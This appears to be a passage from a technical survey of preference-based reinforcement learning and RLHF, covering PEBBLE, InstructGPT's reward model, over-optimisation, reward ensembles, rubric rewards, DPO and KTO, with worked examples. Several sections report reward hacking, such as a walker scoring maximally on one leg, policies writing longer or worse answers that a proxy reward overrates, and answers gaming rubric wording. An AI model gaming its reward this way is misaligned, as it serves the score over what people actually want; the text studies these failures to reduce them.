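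Each of 20 people spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons. They averaged 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute. On HalfCheetah and Swimmer, two tasks with a true reward for measuring performance, the agents trained on ratings did as well as or better than those trained on comparisons. People also found rating less demanding than comparing.

White and colleagues argue that a comparison carries only one bit of information, but a rating with two classes also carries at most one bit. The advantage of ratings probably came from the larger number of answers and from letting people rate two clips as bad instead of having to prefer one. The study is also too small to be conclusive, with only seven people per task.

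People may become stricter or more tired as they rate clips during a session, and ratings don't distinguish between clips in the same class. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and later refining the reward model with comparisons. This fits Ji and Chen's finding that live ratings often worked better when converted into comparisons between moments a few seconds apart.

A comparison also leaves out how much better the preferred clip was. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the strength of each preference when training the reward model. In simulated control tasks, this made the model only slightly more accurate, and the differences were generally within the margin of error.

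### PEBBLE's two stores

The 2017 system stores its comparisons but discards most of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because these cope well with a changing reward, but they require the agent to play much more.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead uses an off-policy algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). It therefore has a replay buffer of the agent's steps as well as a preference store, which contains pairs of clips with the person's answers.

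The rewards in the replay buffer are the reward model's predictions, so PEBBLE relabels every saved step each time that model changes, but it does not have to relabel the stored preferences.

PEBBLE also changes the start of training. A random policy mostly twitches, which gives people little to compare, so for about the first 10,000 steps PEBBLE rewards the agent for reaching states far from those it has already saved. By the time people see any clips, the agent moves in more varied ways.

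### One step through relabelling

Suppose a simulated two-legged walker drags its left leg as it moves forward during the initial exploration. The software saves the step with a reward of 1.3 for reaching an unfamiliar state.

A person then answers the first set of questions and mostly prefers clips in which the walker moves forward. The new reward model gives the saved step a reward of 0.2, which replaces the 1.3. In the next set, the person compares clips of dragging with clips of walking on both legs and prefers the walking. The updated reward model gives the step a reward of −0.4. The step's state, action and next state stay the same throughout.

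SAC's critic, the network that estimates the value of each action, learns from these numbers. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, its target for a saved step is

reward + γ × value of the next state.

With γ = 0.99 and a next state worth 10, the target changes as follows:

| Time | Saved reward | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Initial exploration | 1.3 | 11.2 |
| After the first comparisons | 0.2 | 10.1 |
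| After the second comparisons | −0.4 | 9.5 |

Without relabelling, the critic would keep training toward a value of 11.2 for dragging the leg. If the walker dragged its leg again later, the buffer would contain two nearly identical steps with rewards of 1.3 and −0.4, and the critic's estimate would end up somewhere between the values they imply. The value of the next state would also be wrong, since it depends on the rewards of later steps, so the full effect is larger than the table shows.

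Relabeling the buffer requires running the reward model on every saved step, but no new simulation or human feedback.

### What PEBBLE achieved

In most of the tests, a program answered the questions by comparing the clips' true rewards. In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward after 1,400 of these answers. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO and gave it up to 2,100 answers, but it did worse than PPO trained on the true reward.

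The PEBBLE paper also tested versions of the method with parts removed, using a task with a four-legged robot. Relabelling alone improved the results considerably, and adding the initial exploration improved them further.

Robot-arm tasks needed many more comparisons. PEBBLE again matched training on the true reward in six tasks, such as opening a drawer, but the number of answers ranged from thousands to 50,000. At four seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person about 56 hours.

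Lee and colleagues answered the questions themselves in a few experiments. One used Walker, a two-legged robot whose benchmark reward encourages an upright body and forward speed. An agent trained on this reward achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg, since the formula doesn't require both. Another agent, trained with 200 human comparisons, walked on both legs.

The PEBBLE researchers also taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, while Christiano et al. used 900 in 2017. This suggests a large improvement, although nobody tested the two systems side by side with the same person answering.

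A program that always picks the clip with the higher reward is an unrealistically good teacher. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) simulated teachers with various human failings. When the teacher gave wrong answers, such as picking the worse clip 10% of the time, PEBBLE and the PPO version often did badly. Training the reward model on slightly less certain labels didn't help. But in the four-legged task, a simulated teacher that called close pairs a tie, or skipped poor pairs, produced better agents than one that always chose the better clip. Forcing people to choose one clip may therefore waste useful information.

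### Questions about old behaviour

One way to try to get by with fewer comparisons is to ask people about the pairs for which the reward models' predictions are least certain. This helped with the four-legged robot, but in easier tasks it was often hardly better than choosing pairs at random.

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. A replay buffer contains much behaviour that the agent has since abandoned. The reward models' predictions may be very uncertain for a clip of the walker falling over backwards, but if the agent no longer does this, an answer about that clip will improve the reward model without helping the policy. In a simple navigation task, Hu and colleagues found that both random selection and selection by disagreement usually picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited.

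They also give a bound that supports this argument. If the reward model has an average error of ε on the steps the current policy takes, then the resulting error in the estimated values is at most

ε / (1 − γ),

plus the critic's own error. Errors on behaviour that the policy never produces don't appear in the bound. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can become a value error of 1, so accuracy on current behaviour matters a great deal.

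To fix this, Hu and colleagues pick clips from the latest 10 attempts in most tasks, instead of the latest 100 as in the standard PEBBLE code. They also draw half of each training batch for the critic from those recent attempts, where the reward model is now most accurate. Finally, they cut each pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs that keep the original answer, which gives the reward model more examples.

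| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | New method | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |

The improvement is clear for two-legged walking. For the drawer, it is much smaller than the variation between runs, since both methods had standard deviations above 40 percentage points. A program again answered all the questions.

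In three walking and running tasks, changing only the choice of clips gave considerably better results than PEBBLE. Drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole replay buffer made the results worse. But clips in a very small pool come from the same few attempts and can look so similar that comparing them reveals little.

PEBBLE has this problem because it keeps old experience, which is otherwise its main advantage. The 2017 system doesn't, because it always collects feedback on new attempts.

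### New kinds of comparison

Recent systems still use much of this design. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model supplies the preferences, and the software relabels all the saved steps whenever the reward model changes. *PrefMoE* (2026) fits the reward model once to a fixed set of human comparisons, relabels the whole buffer, and then trains the policy without collecting new experience. As in the Pong test, nobody can correct the reward model later, but the risk is smaller because the training algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning, is designed to stay close to actions in the saved data.

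In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people record both their choice between two clips and the reason for it, and the reward model learns to predict both. The policy then trains on this learned reward together with an ordinary task reward.

*OHP-RL* (2026) obtains comparisons without asking people for them. When a person takes control of a robot, the software records in a separate preference buffer the person's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected. RECAP saves corrections without a rejected alternative.

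### Judgements by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes both images and text, so it can pick which of two pictures of a robot better matches a written description of the task. RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, uses such a model to make all the comparisons. The person only writes the description, and the stored preferences all come from the model.

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, found that large models take about five seconds to answer each question, roughly as long as a person. Their method, ROVED, gets most of its answers from a small model that measures how closely each image matches the task description. The small model takes less than a hundredth of a second, but its answers are often wrong.

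ROVED therefore checks each answer against the reward model and keeps the answer if the two roughly agree. If the reward model gives the answer a probability below one in a thousand, ROVED reverses the answer. It sends some of the cases in between to a more reliable judge, either a person or a large model, and uses the replies to improve the small model as well.

In eight robot-arm tasks, ROVED performed as well as PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer answers from the reliable judge. Reversing answers carries some risk, however, because a reward model that is confidently wrong will create training data that reinforces its mistake.

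Vision-language models also often decline to answer. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on pairs of images from the same recording. When the images were one to five frames apart, the models declined 76% of the time, and only 62% of the answers they gave were right. When the images were more than 30 frames apart, they declined 28% of the time and their answers were almost always right.

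With simpler prompts, the models also tended to choose the image in one position, often the later one, regardless of content. Wu and colleagues reduced this bias by having the model describe each image separately before comparing them.

SPEAR trains a small network to predict whether the model will answer a question, and gives priority to questions that are both answerable and informative. In a drawer-opening task, SPEAR needed 960 questions to reach a success rate of 30%, while RL-VLM-F needed 1,640. The numbers of usable answers were closer, at 676 for SPEAR and 729 for RL-VLM-F. Most of the reduction in questions therefore came from avoiding those the model would not answer, and the answers were only slightly more useful.

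SPEAR discards all unanswered pairs, including those in which the model detects no difference. The 2017 system would have stored a clear tie as a preference split equally between the two clips, so SPEAR may lose some information.

Across six simulated tasks, SPEAR succeeded 88.9% of the time and RL-VLM-F 65.1%. But SPEAR also starts training with a reward function that a vision-language model wrote as code, so better questions account for only part of the difference. *CoRe* (2026) combines the two kinds of reward more closely. It uses a model's preferences both to improve a reward formula and to train a reward model that covers finer details. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) instead trains the policy directly on the model's preferences.

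Wu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm from scratch. It learned to open a drawer after 720 comparisons, to open a window after 660 and to push a ball after 500. At about one second per step, learning to open the drawer took roughly five hours of movement. The vision-language model made all the comparisons, but a person had to put the drawer, window or ball back in place after every 50 steps.

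## Ranked answers and a reward model for language models: InstructGPT

A reward model fitted to human comparisons can score text as well as video clips. OpenAI used one to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three stages. First, people wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. People then ranked the model's answers, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

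InstructGPT's immediate forerunner was OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to them and used it to train a policy with PPO. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries. InstructGPT extended the method from summarisation to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers submitted.

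### From one ranking to 36 comparisons

OpenAI's instructions to its raters include the example prompt "Write a story about a wise frog". For a prompt like this, the software shows a rater between four and nine answers, and the rater ranks them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. OpenAI dropped tied pairs, whereas Christiano and colleagues had stored a tie as half a preference for each clip.

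The reward model is a language model with 6 billion parameters. In place of its last layer, which would predict the next token, it has a layer that outputs one number. It reads the prompt and one answer at a time. For each prompt, training reduces the loss

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of log σ(r_better − r_worse),

where r is the score of an answer and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, without the allowance for random answers. Suppose a rater ranks four frog stories A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the model currently gives them 2.0, 1.0, 1.5 and 0:

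| Rater's choice | Difference in score | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| A over D | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| B over C | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 |
| B over D | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |

The average loss is 0.40. The model scores B and C in the wrong order, and this pair accounts for about 40% of the total, so the update mainly raises B's score and lowers C's. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

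OpenAI found that it had to train the reward model on all the pairs from a prompt together. When it shuffled the pairs from every prompt into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it fitted the training answers too closely and did worse on new ones. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling, the same answer can be used in up to eight separate updates. The pairs also overlap, because ranking A above B and B above C already implies that A beats C. When all 36 pairs go into one update, the network processes each answer once and uses the nine scores for every comparison. This took much less computation, and the model predicted new rankings considerably better. A second pass over the data still caused overfitting.

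### Three datasets and about 40 raters

Each stage had its own set of prompts, and people contributed something different to each:

| Stage | Training prompts | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | None |

The 33,207 rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, ignoring ties. Most of the ranked answers came from models trained only by imitation, and some from earlier PPO policies.

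OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for agreement with its own researchers. They agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. To test whether the reward model had only learned the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of raters' preferences in the training groups and 69.6% in the group left out. Because the raters disagree on more than a quarter of the pairs, a single score can't predict their preferences much more accurately than this.

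The reward still reflects the opinions of a small group of people following instructions. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed these priorities in the final evaluation.

### How one score changes the policy

In the PPO stage, the policy writes a new frog story, say 100 tokens long. The reward model reads the prompt and the complete story and outputs a single score of 1.5. The software then subtracts a KL penalty, which depends on how far the policy has moved from the model that learned by imitation:

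reward = score − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)).

Here π(answer) is the probability that the current policy writes exactly this story, and π₀(answer) is the probability that the imitation model does. Suppose the logarithm of their ratio is 10. The current policy is then about 22,000 times as likely to write the story, which sounds enormous but amounts to an average increase of about 10.5% in the probability of each token. With OpenAI's penalty weight β of 0.02, the reward is

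1.5 − 0.02 × 10 = 1.3.

The average of this log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from producing only one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

PPO then has to divide the result among 100 tokens. The software charges the penalty token by token, an average of 0.002 each, and adds the 1.5 at the last token. There is no discounting, so the rewards still add up to 1.3. As in RECAP, a value function predicts how much reward is still to come, here starting as a copy of the reward model. Suppose it predicts 0.9 before a certain token and 1.1 after it. In the simplest version of the calculation, that token has an advantage of

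−0.002 + 1.1 − 0.9 ≈ +0.2,

and PPO makes it more likely. A token that lowers the prediction gets a negative advantage, even in a story that scores well overall. GRPO, by contrast, would give all 100 tokens the same advantage.

OpenAI generated about 256,000 answers in batches of 512 and used each answer in one update. As usual with on-policy training, the system can then discard the answer, its score and its log-ratio, but the rankings remain useful for fitting later reward models.

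When people rated models trained with different penalty weights, the best weights were around 0.01 and 0.02, while both 0 and 2 gave poor results. A weight of 2 would have deducted 20 points from the frog story's score of 1.5. PPO also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Even a penalty weight of 2 didn't fix this, but mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text largely did.

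### What InstructGPT gained

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. People who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the policy hadn't simply fit the preferences of the raters who trained it.

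Some of this improvement came from the written answers in the first stage. In 73% of comparisons, InstructGPT beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had only learned by imitation, and this is a better measure of what the rankings added.

### Rising scores and falling quality

A reward model is accurate only for answers somewhat similar to the ones that people have judged. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies with different penalty weights and had raters compare the results with summaries by the writers of the original texts. A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. This is over-optimisation, the form of reward hacking most typical of learned rewards.

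The reward model in the summarisation work also favoured longer summaries more than people did. When raters improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy can therefore gain reward by writing longer summaries than people want.

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the truth, or "gold" score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

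They did this in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the software returns the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the weights unchanged. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

In these formulas, α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it (this β is unrelated to the penalty weight). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning gives:

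| Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 0 |

Training past a distance of about 4.5 makes the policy worse, and at 12.2 it is no better than at the start. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so an engineer watching only that score would not see the decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that it also predicted the results with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has less evidence behind it and can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) nevertheless found that the same formula fits results from methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model.

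Larger proxies were harder to exploit, as were proxies trained on more comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but both reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy will then write answers longer than any that people have judged. This explanation also fits the endless rallies in Pong. The experiment leaves out another source of error, since human raters can prefer an answer that only looks right.

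### Deciding how far to go

The KL penalty is the usual protection, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it only had the same effect as stopping early. When policies had moved the same distance from their starting point, those trained with the penalty had no better gold scores than those trained without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can't make a reward model more reliable, and engineers still need to know how far to let the policy move.

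Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of human feedback. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The best of n random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so each doubling of n adds less. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and a policy has no information about the quality of the rest. If K is much smaller than log M, the policy can't make full use of the feedback. If it is much larger, the policy has room to exploit the reward model's errors.

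Under the formula, returns diminish steeply. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6, but raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. With error-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels contained errors. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of quickly diminishing returns than of the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

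### Several reward models at once

Disagreement within an ensemble, which Christiano and colleagues used to choose clips, can also serve to lower the reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models and compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose one model wrongly gives an answer a very high score:

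| Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The plain average favours the answer with the error, while both cautious methods favour the other one.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment but made 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-n sampling, both cautious methods avoided over-optimisation and performed up to about 75% better than single reward models. With PPO, the cautious methods still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

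However, the five models had started from the same pre-trained network and used the same comparisons, so they were likely to share many errors. If all five overrate long answers, even the lowest of their scores will be too high. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when each member was pre-trained separately, but even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that averaging more models removes their independent errors but leaves any bias they share.

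### Fresh comparisons

New human judgements can correct a shared error if people see the answers that score well because of it. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing training into k rounds, and fitting a new reward model before each one, would raise the final gold score by βd log k for the same total distance d. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round, but hadn't tested this.

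*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes four rounds of RLHF with a small policy of 410 million parameters. A gold model again replaced people in comparing new answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. Over-optimisation tended to decrease as the reward models improved, but the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

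In this experiment, fitting each new reward model to every comparison collected so far worked much better than using only the latest comparisons or a sample of constant size. Restarting the policy from the original imitation model each round was also more reliable than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

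InstructGPT's reward model outputs a score without an explanation. *Libra* (2025) contrasts such models with generative reward models, which read a prompt, one or more answers and a set of criteria, then write a judgement. The judgement ends in a score or a choice, which the software extracts to use as a reward.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of this kind to reason at length before choosing the better answer. The models first learned to imitate good examples of this reasoning, then practised through reinforcement learning, with a reward for choosing the answer that people had preferred. A simple program can compute this reward by comparing the model's choice with the stored preference, so a hand-written reward function trains the learned one. On average across three benchmarks, the RM-R1 models beat much larger ones by up to 4.9%. *Think-RM* (2025) uses the same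 two stages.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that generative reward models also handle unfamiliar data better. That matters for over-optimisation, since a policy in training keeps producing unfamiliar answers. But benchmarks for reward models mostly test whether they can pick the better of some existing answers. They don't measure what happens after thousands of updates have trained a policy to produce answers that score well.

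Some systems use a general language model as the judge and collect no rankings. In one set-up in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), Qwen3-14B scores each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer. The software rescales the score to between 0 and 1 and passes it to GRPO. In another version, the judge uses a list of criteria that the same model wrote before training.

### Rubrics as rewards

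Such a list is a rubric, and rubrics have become a common source of reward for tasks with no single correct answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model turn a question and a reference answer into weighted criteria of four kinds. For a question about taking ibuprofen with a stomach ulcer, they might be:

- Essential: warns that ibuprofen can make an ulcer bleed
- Important: explains why
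- Optional: is concise
- Pitfall: avoids suggesting aspirin, which carries the same risk

A language model then checks an answer against each criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which the reward is the fraction of criteria that the answer meets. An answer that meets three of the four gets 0.75, whether it fails by being too wordy or by leaving out the warning about bleeding. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the more general formula, a weighted sum. If the weights are 5, 3, 1 and 3, and the sum is divided by their total of 12, the wordy answer gets 0.92 and the one without the warning gets 0.58. ThinkingBox multiplies its checks, so it would give both answers zero.

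Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that fixed weights represent how important a criterion is, but not how well it separates the answers the policy is currently writing. If every answer includes a required warning, for example, that criterion no longer helps to tell them apart. They borrowed a statistical model from educational testing that treats an answer's pattern of passes and failures as evidence of one underlying quality, much as an examiner might estimate a student's ability from easy and hard questions. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with these rewards scored 1.7 points higher across four sets of tasks than one trained with standard GRPO.

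*Autorubric* (2026) measured the effect of training a model on rubrics. It used 402 prompts with complicated instructions, and experts had prepared an average of 7.4 pass-or-fail criteria for each. On the 81 prompts held back from training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter, so the model hadn't raised its score by writing more. But *Autorubric* used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, which probably exaggerates the gain. The score on the training prompts peaked in the third pass over the data and then declined.

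Rubrics can also supplement a reward computed by code, for example by penalising faulty steps in a maths solution that reaches the right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, describes a system that used checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either alone.

A policy can still exploit a rubric, for example by mentioning the risk of bleeding in a sentence that doesn't answer the question. The survey of rubric-guided training compares this to overfitting, with the policy adapting to the exact wording of fragile criteria. An engineer who notices the problem can at least read and rewrite the criterion. In InstructGPT's reward model, a similar flaw would be spread across 6 billion weights, and correcting it would take new rankings.

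## Training on stored judgements without a reward model: DPO and KTO

InstructGPT's rankings affected the policy only through a reward model, whose scores PPO then used. The PPO stage involves four networks (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function) and generates new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same kind of saved comparisons can train the policy through ordinary supervised learning. Its method, DPO, needs only the policy and a frozen reference model, and it generates no answers during training.

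### From the best policy to a loss

DPO starts from the same goal as InstructGPT's PPO stage, which is a high average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r(x, y), mathematicians already knew the policy that achieves this goal best:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and β is 0.1:

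| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.2 | 1.48 | 65% |
| B | 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 35% |

Here Z is 1.48 + 0.80 = 2.28. A real language model has far too many possible answers to sum over. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

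r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

For answer A, the two terms are 0.118 and 0.082, which add up to the reward of 0.2. For answer B, they are −0.082 and 0.082, which add up to 0.

The last term is the same for both answers because Z depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so this term cancels. In the example, 0.118 − (−0.082) gives the correct difference of 0.2 without using Z.

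The final step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown best policy. If y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss for a saved comparison is

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

This is the loss for InstructGPT's reward model, with β times a log-ratio in place of each score.

### One saved pair

A record for DPO might look like this:

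| Field | Saved value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Write a story about a wise frog" |
| Chosen answer | the text of story A |
| Rejected answer | the text of story B |
| Reference log-probability of A (optional) | −120 |
| Reference log-probability of B (optional) | −110 |

The reference model doesn't change during training, so the software can compute the last two numbers once and then remove that model from memory. If an engineer later chooses a different reference model, these numbers go out of date, much like the rewards in PEBBLE's replay buffer. The engineer can still use the other three fields to train any language model.

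Suppose that after some training the policy gives the stories log-probabilities of −118 and −111. The log-ratios are then +2 and −1, which means that the policy is 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write story A and 0.37 times as likely to write story B. With β = 0.1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

σ(0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1)) = σ(0.3) ≈ 57%,

and the loss is −log 0.574 ≈ 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy was identical to the reference model, these values were 50% and 0.69.

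If P is the predicted probability, the update is

change in weights = α × β × (1 − P) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)].

In the example, β × (1 − P) is about 0.043, so the update has the same form as two policy-gradient updates, with an advantage of +0.043 for story A and −0.043 for story B. The update shrinks as P approaches 100%, and it would be larger if the policy ranked the stories in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could cause a language model to degenerate.

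### The reward model inside the policy

Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio an implicit reward. Anyone with the policy and the reference model can calculate it for any answer. Here it is +0.2 for story A and −0.1 for story B. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward function compatible with the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect the comparisons or the best policy.

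DPO uses feedback directly, but less so than COACH. COACH uses a rating as the advantage itself, while DPO treats a choice as evidence about an underlying reward, as reward-model training does. In DPO, the same weights represent that reward and generate the answers, so an engineer can't test the reward separately before training the policy, and removing the effect of a bad comparison means training the policy again. DPO doesn't avoid over-optimisation either.

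Another difficulty is that the implicit reward can rank two answers correctly while the policy is still more likely to write the worse one. In the frog stories, the implicit reward ranks A above B, as the person did, but the policy is about 1,100 times as likely to write B because the reference model gave B a much higher probability.

In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. These experiments used small models and left open how well DPO would do against more carefully tuned PPO.

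### KTO learns from single answers

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss for answers that a person has marked good or bad, so each record contains a prompt, one answer and a label. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

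KTO gives each answer a value based on its log-ratio ℓ, the same quantity that DPO uses:

value of a good answer = λ_good × σ(β(ℓ − z))
value of a bad answer = λ_bad × σ(β(z − ℓ)).

Training raises the average value. The weights λ are normally 1. The reference point z is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. With β = 0.1 and z = 1, a good answer with a log-ratio of +2 has a value of σ(0.1) ≈ 0.52, and a bad answer with a log-ratio of −1 has a value of σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55.

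If the policy makes a good answer more likely through a change that also shifts its other answers, the reference point z rises too and cancels the gain. The policy therefore does better by learning what is specific to the good answer.

Calculating z exactly would require sampling new answers from the policy, which is slow. The software instead matches each prompt with the answer to a different prompt in the same batch, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased, but leaving z out lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 4 percentage points in one test.

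People may give many more labels of one kind than of the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(λ_good × number of good answers) / (λ_bad × number of bad answers)

lies between 1 and 1.5. With 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones, λ_bad can stay at 1 while λ_good should be between 10 and 15. To test this, they discarded 90% of the good answers from a balanced dataset and set λ_good to 13.33. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on what remained still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. For tasks such as avoiding toxic language, they suggest giving bad answers more weight instead.

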